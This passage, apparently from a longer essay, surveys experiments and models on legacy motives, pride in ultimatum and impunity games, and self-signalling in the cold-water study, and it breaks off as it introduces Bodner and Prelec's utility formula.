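Psychologists have tried to study the wish for a legacy more directly. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, recruited 312 Americans online and asked half of them to write a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The others wrote nothing. Everyone then had a chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to Trees for the Future, an environmental charity. The essay writers promised $3.34 on average, and the others promised $2.31.

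The design had two weaknesses. People who have just written for six and a half minutes may behave differently from people who have not, whatever they wrote about. The instructions also encouraged participants to think about good they could do, such as teaching skills to others, so the essay may have made them feel helpful as well as mindful of their legacy. Zaval and colleagues found only marginal evidence that a stronger wish for a legacy accounted for the larger donations.

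Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), including Markowitz, who had worked on the original study, repeated the exercise with more people in *Responsibility to future generations* and registered their analysis in advance. They gave the legacy exercise to 527 people and asked 552 others to write about their morning and evening routines, which removes the first weakness. The legacy group promised only 26 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 11 cents less to 64 cents more, well short of the original difference of $1.03. The legacy group did say they intended to do more for the environment. Writing a letter to a stranger who would be 28 in 2050 raised donations by 49 cents, though such a letter has little to do with the writer's own fame.

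Other results are more favourable. In *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action* (2020), prompting people to think about their legacy raised donations to an environmental charity. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues (2020) had 180 people play a game in groups of six. Each group could save its members' money by paying enough into a shared climate account. Groups cooperated well when they would receive the saved money the next day, and badly when it would go towards planting trees for future generations. Cooperation recovered when players read three messages meant to make them want to leave a legacy. Only one of these messages was about death and what people leave behind. Another stressed how powerless future generations are, and the third described soldiers who had died in the Second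 World War so that later generations could live in peace. The effect could therefore have come from guilt or gratitude rather than a wish for a legacy.

None of these experiments separates the library donor's wish to make a difference after her death from her wish to be remembered for it. Zha, Li and Zhang (2026) tested the two wishes separately in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*. They had 230 people in China write about the impact they wanted to have, write about how they wanted to be remembered, or do neither. Participants then each divided ten tokens between themselves and a forest account that future players would depend on. Those who wrote about impact gave the forest account 6.48 tokens on average, compared with 5.67 in the control group. Those who wrote about being remembered gave 6.01, which was not significantly more than the control group.

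This result need not mean that the wish to be remembered is weak, because the game was anonymous and giving tokens to the forest could not make anyone famous. A person who wanted only to be remembered had no reason to give more, just as she would have no reason to pay for a library without her name on it. Zha and colleagues offer the same explanation. The donations to Trees for the Future brought no public credit either, so none of these donation experiments gave participants a choice like the donor's. A better test would vary whether the gift carried the giver's name and whether the name would last beyond her lifetime.

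### Real outcomes and pleasant beliefs

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that anyone cares about what happens after their death. On this view, the donor is paying for the pleasure of expecting the library to stand after she dies. Every real choice she makes will fit this account as long as she believes the library will stand, because any choice she expects to produce the library also gives her that pleasure.

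In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank and believed it was all really happening. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do. If he is right, we care about more than our experiences.

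The donor could face a more modest version. She can pay $10 million for the library, or pay a hypnotist $1 million to convince her that she has paid for it and that it will stand for centuries. The hypnotist will also make her forget meeting him. She can spend the other $9 million on herself, and he will give her an innocent explanation for the extra comfort. She should hire him if she wants only pleasant beliefs, but turn him down if she wants the library.

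A little notation makes the difference exact. Let w be a complete history of the world, including everything after her death, and let e(w) be everything she experiences in it. A utility function over experiences has the form V(e(w)). Now take two histories in which she lives exactly the same life and dies happy, believing that the library will stand. In w₁ it stands for three hundred years. In w₂ the university knocks it down the morning after her funeral. Since e(w₁) = e(w₂), it follows that

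V(e(w₁)) = V(e(w₂)),

whatever function V is. A utility function over histories can simply set U(w₁) = 1 and U(w₂) = 0. So if she prefers w₁ to w₂, utility over the world can represent her preference and utility over her own experiences cannot. Giving her pleasures different weights, or adding new kinds of pleasure, will not help, because the two histories contain the same pleasures. A similar difficulty arises for an artificial agent if the rewards for its work would come only after it has stopped running.

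The sceptic could reply that the donor may turn the hypnotist away because the thought of being fooled is unpleasant while she is deciding, in which case her refusal would be about her experiences. But the unpleasantness would last only until she forgot the meeting, and she would have to weigh it against the years of comfort that $9 million could buy. It is also hard to see why the thought would upset her so much if she cares only about how things feel.

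There is better reason to doubt Nozick's prediction about what people would choose. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and whether they wanted to leave. In some versions of the question, about half wanted to stay, so some of the reluctance to plug in may be reluctance to change one's life. But the other half wanted to leave for a reality they knew little about, and a person who cared only about experiences would have no obvious reason to do that. The formal point about the donor holds if even one person prefers w₁ to w₂.

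### Whether the dead can lose anything

The Greek philosopher Epicurus would have said that the university doesn't harm her if it knocks the library down, since death is nothing to a person who no longer exists. Thomas Nagel replied in 1970 that people can suffer misfortunes they never experience. His example is a man whose friends despise him behind his back but are always polite to his face. But that man is alive, so there is somebody for the misfortune to happen to.

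George Pitcher tried to meet this difficulty in 1984 by arguing that the victim is the living woman, who was already, without knowing it, someone whose great project would fail. The demolition makes this true of her earlier life without causing anything in the past, much as the end of the world during the next presidency would make it true that today's president was the second-to-last. Ernest Partridge had argued against such views in 1981 on the grounds that interests need someone to hold them and a dead person holds none. A critic can also accept that the demolition makes something true of the living woman but deny that this harms her, since every day of her life would have gone the same without it.

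In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked which desires affect how well a person's life goes. He imagined meeting an ill stranger, wanting him to recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers years later, it seems absurd to say that Parfit's life has gone better. Parfit therefore considered a narrower theory that counts only desires about one's own life. A parent's desire to have raised his children well is one of these. On this theory, his life can go worse if his children's lives fail because of how he raised them, even if he is dead by then. The donor's wish to be remembered is clearly about her own life, but her wish for students to have somewhere to read may not be, if she doesn't mind who provides it. The narrower theory thus gives the odd result that the demolition is worse for a vain donor than for a selfless one.

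This dispute is about what is good for the donor, whereas a utility function in the modern sense represents what she prefers. She can prefer w₁ to w₂ while agreeing with Epicurus that neither will be better for her, just as she can prefer that the stranger recover. The dispute matters more to a government that wants to add up people's welfare and has to decide whether to count the wishes of dead donors.

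A utility function over histories can represent a desire for legacy, but a modeller still has to decide which histories count as the donor being remembered. According to ancient writers, a man called Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in 356 BC so that people would remember his name. A model that counts how many people will know a person's name in a hundred years fits Herostratus well, but it also implies that the donor should burn down a library if that would make her better known than building one. She would be appalled because, like the founder who would not want her name on shoddy goods, she cares what people remember her for.

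## People who refuse money out of pride

A founder may turn down an offer of twice her company's value because the buyer once laughed at her. Like the donor who wants to be remembered well, she cares about more than money. Such cases are hard to compare because every insult is different and a founder who refuses one offer may be hoping for a better one. Economists have therefore studied refusals in a short game where no better offer can follow.

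### The ultimatum game

Two strangers have $10 to divide. One, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wanted only money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more.

Real players behave quite differently. In the results Fehr and Schmidt (1999) collected from several countries for *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, about 71 per cent of proposers offered between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent offered less than 20 per cent. Low offers are risky because in many experiments about half of responders refuse less than 30 per cent, according to *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023). *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*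 notes that responders refuse much less often if they think a computer made the offer, so they cannot be refusing only because the sum is small.

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues found that responders were less likely to refuse the same percentage of a larger sum. They ran their experiment in villages in Northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and designed it to produce many low offers. At the highest stakes, almost nobody refused. For years before that, responders had seemed to keep refusing low offers even when the stakes were much larger. In one of the Indonesian experiments that Fehr and Schmidt list, the sum to be divided was worth three months of the players' income. But only 5 per cent of proposers offered less than a fifth of it, so responders had few chances to turn down a small share of a large sum.

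Most people in those villages evidently had a price. That does not show that the founder has one, because a low offer from an anonymous stranger is less personal than being laughed at. A refusal in this game also does not have to come from pride. The responder may feel that taking $2 out of $10 is beneath her, but she may also want to punish the proposer or dislike unequal outcomes.

### Inequity aversion

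Fehr and Schmidt's model relies on the dislike of unequal outcomes. If x is the money a player gets and y is what the other player gets, then

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much she dislikes having less than the other player, and β how much she dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α.

Suppose the proposer offers $2 out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer has $6 more than she does, so her utility is 2 − 6α. If she refuses, they both get nothing and her utility is 0, so she refuses if α is greater than 1/3. A responder with an α of 0.5 would have a utility of 2 − 3 = −1 from accepting $2, so she refuses. She would accept $3, which gives her 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. In general, a responder refuses any share smaller than α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter when α is 0.5.

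The model also explains why people accept very low offers when they have competitors. In a 1997 experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, one proposer made an offer to several responders at once, and a random draw among those who accepted decided who got it. By the fifth round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. If somebody else is going to accept, a responder who refuses gives up her chance of the money without reducing the proposer's share. The experiment was small, and Fehr and Schmidt already knew the result when they wrote, but it is impressive that one formula covers both games.

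The formula fits Andersen and colleagues' result less well. Multiplying the sums by a thousand multiplies every term by a thousand, so a person who refuses $2 out of $10 should also refuse $2,000 out of $10,000. Fehr and Schmidt concede that a constant rate of exchange between money and inequality may not be fully realistic. A modeller could fix this by letting the dislike of inequality grow more slowly than the money. Two other experiments raise problems that no adjustment of this kind can solve.

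### What the proposer could have offered instead

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) limited the proposer in an ultimatum game to two possible splits. One was always $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder, or the equivalent in points, and the other varied from game to game. Fehr and Schmidt's model assigns the same utility to accepting the 8/2 split in every game, because the amounts are the same. Yet the proportion of responders who refused it varied greatly.

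| The proposer's alternative | Responders who refused 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 5 for him, 5 for her | 44% |
| 2 for him, 8 for her | 27% |
| None: both options were 8 for him, 2 for her | 18% |
| 10 for him, 0 for her | 9% |

An offer of 2 suggests that the proposer thinks the responder deserves less than he does if he could have split the money equally, but it is a small kindness if he could have kept everything. Some responders refused even when the proposer had no choice, which fits a dislike of inequality, but that dislike cannot explain why the refusal rates differed in the other three cases.

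Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter. They did not model intentions explicitly because that requires a more difficult kind of game theory, which at the time covered only simple two-player games.

### Refusals that cost only the person who refuses

In an impunity game, the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does. If he offers her $2 of $10 and she refuses, he still has $8 and she has nothing. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary ultimatum game. About as many refused when the proposer would never learn their decision.

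These refusals are a bigger problem for the inequity model than Falk and colleagues' result. A responder who accepts $2 is $6 behind the proposer, so her utility is 2 − 6α. If she refuses, she is $8 behind him, and her utility is 0 − 8α. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, so the more she dislikes being behind, the more reason she has to take the money. Refusing doesn't punish the proposer either, and in the private version she can't even use it to tell him that he has behaved badly.

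However, the experimenters could have known who refused. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) removed this possibility in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*. Each of their Chinese students took an envelope alone into a cubicle. It contained a share of 10 yuan, supposedly offered by an earlier participant. Most envelopes held 2 yuan. The student either pocketed the money or left it in the envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. Of the 83 students who were offered 2 yuan and knew that the proposer would never learn their choice, 31 per cent left the money. When an experimenter watched in the cubicle, 58 per cent left it.

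Nearly a third of the students gave up money when nobody would know, though 2 yuan was only about 30 American cents. Their other answers are a reason for caution. When Ma and colleagues asked about imaginary offers under the same private conditions, 26 per cent of students said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10, which is hardly an insulting offer. Some may have disliked taking more than their share, and others may not have taken the question seriously.

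Buskens and colleagues found far fewer such refusals. Proposers in their experiment chose between an equal split and an 80-20 split without knowing whether the responder was playing an ultimatum game or an impunity game. Responders refused 33 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game, even though they reported being angrier there. Buskens and colleagues concluded that people refuse in order to affect the proposer's payoff, and that anger alone does not make them refuse.

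The two results may be compatible. Buskens and colleagues' participants played 48 rounds, whereas each of Ma and colleagues' students made one decision about actual coins or notes. A person might refuse money once to keep her self-respect but find it tiresome to keep refusing. The experiments show that some people refuse privately, but if this explanation is right, they cannot give a single figure for how many.

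Pride may explain some of these refusals better than anger. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found that people who tended to have positive feelings, and few negative ones, refused more unfair offers. If refusals came from poor control of anger, we would expect these people to refuse fewer. Dunn and colleagues suggest that cheerful people think they are worth more, although they inferred this from the pattern of refusals. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, doubted that responders refuse out of a general commitment to fairness, and argued that they may be avoiding an inferior status.

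### Counting the insult as part of the outcome

Amartya Sen had already used an example about politeness to show the problem that Falk and colleagues found. A dinner guest who would like an apple leaves the last one in the bowl for somebody else, but would have taken one if there had been two. Her ranking of "apple" and "nothing" depends on what else is available, which Sen called menu dependence, so no fixed pair of numbers for the two options can represent her choices.

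The responder's case differs slightly because her own options stay the same, to take 2 or refuse it, while the proposer's options change. The difficulty for a utility function is the same. If she refuses 2 when he could have offered 5 but accepts it when he had no choice, then taking 2 must be worth both less and more than getting nothing.

The contradiction disappears if "takes 2" and "takes 2 from a man who has insulted her" are different outcomes. She loses utility k by taking money from someone whose offer was an insult. If α is 0.2 and k is 1, then taking 2 is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 when he had no choice, and she accepts. When he could have offered 5, taking 2 is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and she refuses. A utility function can therefore represent both choices.

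In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule that limits how modellers can re-describe outcomes. Two outcomes count as different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, a man called Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from merely staying at home. Broome's rule allows this distinction if it is rational to care about having been a coward.

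By the same rule, a modeller can treat an insulting $2 and an innocent $2 as different outcomes, but not $2 in a blue envelope and $2 in a white one, assuming the colour gives nobody a reason to care. Drawing this line requires a view about what is worth caring about. The consistency axioms do not supply that view, and people have disagreed about it. A gentleman of 1750 might have thought it rational to refuse money from a man who kept his hat on. Most people today would find this absurd, so they would not treat the hat as a difference between outcomes.

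If a man reliably turns down money from men in hats, economists who want to forecast his refusals should include the hat in their model, whether or not his attitude is sensible. Broome's rule helps us judge whether a person is rational, which a forecaster doesn't need to know.

### Whether the repaired model rules anything out

k has to vary to fit Falk and colleagues' table. Responders refused an offer of 2 much less often when the proposer's alternative was to give 8 than when it was to give 5, presumably because few people expect a stranger to keep only 2 for himself. If an offer were insulting whenever the proposer could have given more, they would have refused equally often in both cases. The insult therefore depends on what he could reasonably have been expected to do. Choosing a separate k for each row after seeing the results would again leave the model open to the charge that it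 is empty.

The model's predictions for other games are more useful. In the ultimatum game, a responder refuses an insulting offer of 2 if 2 − 6α − k < 0, so k > 2 − 6α. In the private impunity game, she refuses if 2 − 6α − k < −8α, so k > 2 + 2α. Since α cannot be negative, the second condition is at least as hard to meet. The model therefore implies that anyone who refuses an offer in private would also refuse it in the ultimatum game, if she finds it equally insulting in both.

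The available results are consistent with this. Yamagishi and colleagues and Buskens and colleagues both found more refusals in the ultimatum game. A stricter test would be to look for people who refuse an offer of 2 in private but accept it when refusing would cost the proposer his 8. If many people did this, the repaired model would be wrong about them.

A fixed k matters less as the stakes rise. The responder with an α of 0.2 and a k of 1 refuses $2 out of $10, but $2,000 out of $10,000 is worth 2,000 − 1,200 − 1 = 799 to her, so she takes it. This matches what happened in the Indian villages, but a fixed k would be wrong for the founder if she would not sell to her rival at any price. Her k would have to rise with every offer, perhaps because a larger sum would look more like proof that he could buy her.

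### Utility that depends on beliefs

In these examples, the responder feels insulted because of what she thinks the proposer thinks of her. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed a theory of psychological games, in which a player's utility can depend directly on beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. In ordinary game theory, beliefs affect a player's choice only because she uses them to judge which outcomes are likely.

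Suppose a responder's friends will hear whether she took an insulting $2. Let q be the probability that, as she sees it, they expect her to refuse, and suppose that taking the money costs her 6q in embarrassment. Then

U(take) = 2 − 6q and U(refuse) = 0.

If her friends are sure that she will refuse, q is 1 and taking the money is worth −4, so she refuses. If they are sure that she will take it, q is 0 and taking it is worth 2, so she takes it. Their expectation is correct in both cases. The same woman with the same tastes can therefore refuse money out of pride among one group of friends and take it among another. An observer who knew only the sums she had been offered and whether she took them could not predict her next choice after she moved to a new town.

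A modeller can still count her friends' beliefs as part of the outcome. But those beliefs depend on how her friends expect her to act, which depends on her utility, so the modeller has to solve for beliefs and behaviour together. This example has two stable solutions, and the utility function alone does not determine which one occurs. Matthew Rabin used the same theory in 1993 to model fairness. In his model, people want to be kind to those who mean to be kind to them and to hurt those who mean them harm.

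People can also avoid learning facts that would oblige them to act. *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which responders could choose not to find out whether an offer was unfair, and just over half did so. Ignorance doesn't change the split, so a responder who cares only about the split would want to know, in case she should refuse. But if she fears that an insult would oblige her to give up money, she may prefer not to find out.

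### Esteem from people worth impressing

*Pride and Prejudice* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2008) presents a model in which people value esteem, but how much they value it depends on who gives it. An earlier version assumes that a generous person enjoys being thought generous more if she believes the observers are generous too. That version also accounts for people's reactions to what somebody could have done but did not. The options he didn't choose help to reveal what sort of person he is, and therefore whether his good opinion is worth having.

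In the model, offering a bonus for hard work can make an employee work less. Suppose an employee works hard only if it brings her more than 10 units of benefit. Her employer seems to care about the work, and his esteem is worth 15 to her, so she works hard. He then introduces a bonus worth 5 and a system to check who has earned it. She concludes that he cares only about money, and the value of his esteem to her falls to 3. Hard work now brings her only 5 + 3 = 8, so she stops.

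Ellingsen and Johannesson use this mechanism to explain why bonuses and controls can damage morale, while high pay with no conditions attached can improve it. In *Paying Respect* (2007), they give the example of academics who work hard until retirement even though their salaries are almost fixed. These academics may just love their subject, so the example does not show that they are working for esteem.

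The model fits a founder who would sell to a company she admires but refuse the same price from a rival. It predicts that she might accept the rival's offer if she came to respect him. It fits less well with the students in Ma and colleagues' study, who left money in an envelope when nobody would know, so any esteem they sought could only have been their own.

### Comparing pride with other people's opinions

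Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, tested how closely people's pride follows what others value in 16 countries. One group read short descriptions, such as "he is generous with others", and rated how positively they would view such a person. A separate group rated how much pride they would feel if the descriptions were true of them. In every country, the second group expected to feel more pride about the descriptions that the first group viewed more positively.

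Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, repeated the test with 81 students in Hawaii and preregistered their analysis. Across 25 descriptions, the correlation between average pride and average approval was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Being trustworthy scored 6.7 out of 7 for approval and 6.2 for pride, while being the tallest of one's friends scored 3.8 and 2.7. However, students reported more pride in winning a marathon than in being generous, even though they approved of generosity more.

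People in industrial countries share much of their culture through schools and television, which could make their answers similar. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) therefore went to ten small-scale societies with different languages and ways of making a living. In *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, they report an average correlation of 0.66 between pride and approval within a community, and 0.29 between pride in one community and approval in another. People agree partly across cultures, but their pride matches the opinions of their own neighbours much more closely.

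Sznycer and colleagues think that pride evolved to help people win their neighbours' regard, because a valued person was more likely to get help when she was ill or hungry. A hunter who goes after difficult prey gets meat and also shows his skill. On this theory, anticipated pride lets him add the benefit of being admired to the benefit of the meat when he decides what to hunt:

total value = direct benefit + benefit from other people's regard.

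The correlations are weaker evidence for this theory than they seem. Suppose that everyone in a village thinks honesty is good, and that each person is proud of being honest only for that reason, not because the neighbours approve. Approval and pride would still match, because the villagers share the same standard. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study people who disagree with their neighbours about what is admirable, and see whose standard their pride follows. The studies also asked about imagined achievements and good qualities, and did not give anyone a chance to turn down money. Pride in an achievement such as winning a marathon may differ greatly from the pride that makes a person refuse $2.

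### Pride that a person cannot switch off

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gave a different reason why pride might benefit someone. In his example, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith wants to steal, and Jones would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to get it back. If Smith thinks Jones cares only about money, he will expect to get away with the theft. But if he knows Jones would be outraged enough to go to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone. Jones therefore benefits from being willing to act against his own interests, and he may never have to do so.

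Pride can work in the same way in the ultimatum game. Suppose a proud responder refuses anything less than 4 out of 10. A proportion p of proposers can tell that she is proud and offer her 4. The rest offer 2, which she refuses, so she gets 4p on average. If a humbler responder gets 2 from everybody, the proud one earns more when p is more than one half. Pride therefore helps only if other people can recognise it, and Frank thought they often can, from a reputation or from expressions that are hard to fake.

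Once she has been offered 2, though, she would gain by setting her pride aside and accepting. If she could do this whenever she liked, a proposer who knew it would have no reason to offer 4. Frank's argument therefore requires that she cannot easily set her pride aside, even when it costs her money and nobody is watching. Yamagishi and colleagues interpreted private refusals this way, as the result of emotions that commit people to behaving consistently. The responders in Buskens and colleagues' study seem to have had more control, since they nearly always took the money when refusing could not affect the proposer.

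Frank's argument and the evolutionary theory explain why people might have come to be proud, not what a proud person is trying to get, so neither makes pride an instrumental motive. Someone who is hungry usually wants to eat, whatever the biological benefit of hunger. Likewise, a proud person need not want the help that pride may have brought her ancestors, and an artificial agent need not share its designer's purpose in making pride part of its reward. Frank's argument depends on pride being non-instrumental for at least some people, because a responder who refused low offers only to get better ones later would take the money whenever she was sure that nobody would find out.

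A person could still decide to become proud for instrumental reasons. A young negotiator might notice that touchy colleagues get better terms, and practise taking offence until it comes naturally. She would be practising to get better terms, but ten years later she might refuse an offer because she could not bear to accept it.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, when the proposer would never find out, 58 per cent of students refused with an experimenter in the cubicle and 31 per cent refused alone, so roughly half of the refusals seem to have depended on being seen. The students who refused because they were watched may have feared the consequences of a bad reputation. But they may also have wanted the experimenter's respect for its own sake, as Beth wants her name over the door, and in that case their motive was no more instrumental than that of the students who refused alone.

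## People who endure pain for what it shows about them

A student who leaves 2 yuan in an envelope when nobody will ever know gives up very little money. If she does it to keep her self-respect, she gets some evidence that she is not the sort of person who takes an insulting offer. Other people seem to endure pain, sometimes a great deal of it, to get evidence about themselves.

### Why climb a mountain?

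Loewenstein (1999) argued in *Because It Is There* that serious mountaineering does not fit economists' usual picture, in which people give up time and money to consume things they enjoy. He read climbers' accounts of their expeditions and found that they described mostly misery. A summary of his argument on Greenbook, a trade site for market researchers, lists hardships including extreme cold, frostbite, exhaustion, hunger and snow-blindness. Climbers get no sensory pleasure from these hardships, and few get rich from climbing.

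Loewenstein proposed four other motives. Climbers want to prove to themselves and others what sort of people they are, which he called self-signalling. They also want to finish what they have started, sometimes so badly that they press on to a summit when they should turn round. They want to master a difficult skill, and to find meaning in several senses, including a clearer view of what they care about. A utility function can represent all four motives, but they cast doubt on the narrower idea that utility comes from consumption, which Schumpeter had already rejected for founders.

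Climbers' books are doubtful evidence, though, because misery makes a better story than pleasure. In *A Plea for Risk*, Ebert and Robertson (2013) borrow the mountaineer Nick Colton's distinction between two sorts of climber. The "conqueror" is after a goal, while the "connoisseur" climbs well within her ability and enjoys the movement and the scenery. Climbing is consumption for a connoisseur, much as a concert is. Ebert and Robertson add that most mountaineers are sometimes one and sometimes the other.

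Ebert and Robertson report that about 6.3 climbers die per million hours of climbing on Denali, the highest mountain in North America, compared with roughly 0.46 cyclists per million hours of cycling in Britain. At that rate, someone who spends 500 hours on Denali, or about three weeks, has a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying there. Ebert and Robertson think that climbing can be worthwhile partly because of its risks. Self-signalling would explain why, since a climber learns little about her courage from a safe and easy route. But they also cite studies by Nina Lockwood, who found that risk matters to mountaineers but is not their main motive.

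Researchers could try to measure this motive in money. Johnson (2015), in *High altitude mountain economics*, asked climbers how much an imaginary banker would have to pay them to make up for missing a summit. The six online respondents who wanted to climb Everest asked for nearly twice the cost of the trip, but Johnson had first shown them an offer based on that cost, which probably influenced their answers. He also asked them to imagine missing the summit for reasons beyond their control. A climber who turns back because of a storm learns nothing bad about herself, so if she climbs to prove her resolve, she should want much more money to turn back by choice. A larger survey could include both situations.

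### The cold-water experiment

People climb mountains for scenery, skill and fame as well as proof of character, so climbing is a poor way to study self-signalling. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) devised a painful task that people would endure mainly for what it seemed to show about them.

Quattrone and Tversky told 38 undergraduates that the study was about the medical side of athletics. Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as possible, which was only 30 or 40 seconds according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). The students also rode an exercise bike and heard a short lecture, invented for the study, about two types of heart. They were told that people with one type lived long and healthy lives, while people with the other were prone to heart disease and died younger. Half the students heard that exercise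 made people with good hearts more tolerant of cold water, and half heard that it made them less tolerant. All the students then repeated the cold water test.

Students who thought tolerance was a good sign held on longer than before, and those who thought it was a bad sign took their arms out sooner. Using both versions helped rule out other explanations. If the students had simply wanted to look tough, both groups would have held on longer, and if the exercise had numbed or tired them, both would have changed in the same direction. The exercise also gave each student an innocent explanation for any change.

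Quattrone and Tversky then asked the students whether they had changed their times on purpose. Twenty-nine denied it and nine admitted it, though according to PsyBlog many of the nine blamed a change in the temperature of the water. About 60 per cent of those who denied it believed that they had the good type of heart, compared with about 20 per cent of those who admitted it. This suggests that many of the denials were sincere, since a student who knew she had cheated would also know that her result was worthless. But 20 per cent of nine is only about two students, and a student who lied about cheating could also have lied about what she believed about her heart.

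Quattrone and Tversky found something similar with voting. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, a student could imagine that if she voted, like-minded people would vote too. Students given this theory were more likely to say they would vote, even though a single vote had the same effect on the result under both theories.

### Later experiments

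Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, ran four experiments in which people tracked dots on a screen. Participants heard that working fast was a sign of either high or low intelligence, and they changed their speed to get the flattering result only if the feedback on their performance was vague. A student with an arm in cold water and no clock can't tell exactly how long it has been there, which leaves plenty of room for self-deception. A climber has less room because she knows whether she reached the summit, although she can still be vague about why she turned back.

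*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes an experiment in which self-deception cost money. Eighty-five Princeton students sorted 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, into "male-like" and "female-like" ones. They later sorted the same characters in a different order, but this time guessed the sex of each character before seeing it. They earned two cents for each correct guess and two for each correct sorting. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of earlier participants. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a feminine-looking character could admit her mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. The second choice could not make her guess any more accurate, and would probably lose her the two cents for sorting.

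In one group, the three best guessers would each win $40. These students changed their original sorting to match their guess in 23.4 per cent of trials and to contradict it in 8.6 per cent. In another group, the $40 prizes went to the best sorters, and the figures were 18.3 and 11.7 per cent. Some of the bias may not be self-deception, because having just said "male" might make the next character look male. But that would not explain why the gap was more than twice as large among the students rewarded for guessing, who had more reason to want their guesses to be right.

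Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also describe an unpublished study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch. Consumers would pay relatively more for a virtuous food, such as apples, if the alternatives included cookies than if they were all virtuous, such as organic pasta. Like Sen's dinner guest, they valued the same apple differently depending on what else was available. Choosing the apple shows self-control only if it means turning down something tempting.

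### Choosing an act for what it reveals

The cold-water result is odd if people choose acts for their effects, because keeping an arm in cold water cannot improve anyone's heart. The standard formula for expected utility uses the probability of each outcome given the act, but "given the act" can mean two things. Suppose a good heart has a utility of 100 and the pain of holding on has a utility of −10. Of the people who hold on, 70 per cent have good hearts, and of those who let go, 40 per cent do. If "given the act" means "once I learn that I have done it", the expected utility is 70 − 10 = 60 for holding on and 40 for letting go. If it means "as a result of doing it", the probability of a good heart is the same either way, so the pain makes holding on worse by 10.

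Philosophers call these two readings evidential and causal decision theory. Causal theorists say the student should let go. Many evidential theorists want to agree, and argue that once she notices how much she wants to hold on, she learns nothing more about her heart by actually holding on.

Calvinists faced a similar problem with far more at stake. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, the sociologist Max Weber took their most characteristic belief to be predestination, the doctrine that God had already decided whom to save and that nothing a person did could change his decision. Weber argued that this belief made Calvinists anxious to know whether God had chosen them, and that they worked hard and lived frugally because they saw a disciplined life as a sign that he had.

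A believer in predestination might work hard because she mistakes a sign of salvation for a cause of it. *Predestination and the Protestant Ethic* (Sandroni and Alaoui, 2015) discusses this explanation, which Jon Elster called "magical thinking". If it is right, a theologian should be able to talk her out of working hard by explaining the doctrine. But she might already understand the doctrine and work hard because she wants evidence that she is saved, and then the theologian would not change her mind.

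Philosophy Now's *Predestination and the Wagers of Sin* objects that neither fear of self-loathing nor fear of ostracism accurately describes why Calvinists were pious, because someone who only wanted to appear chosen could have deceived herself or her neighbours and gone on sinning. But deceiving oneself is harder than this suggests, since somebody who examines her conscience every night may need to behave well before she can think well of herself. Still, the objection leaves room for a simpler explanation, that Calvinists obeyed God because they thought they ought to.

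We could not easily tell which of these explanations is right by watching Calvinists work. Sandroni and Alaoui prove that people who believe their salvation is fixed can have utility functions equivalent to those of secular people who feel a moral duty to accumulate wealth. The same function could therefore fit both groups' choices without representing their reasons.

### Bodner and Prelec's formula

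In 1995, Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed a model for people who want good news about themselves:

U(x) = u(x) + λ × E[v(type) | x].

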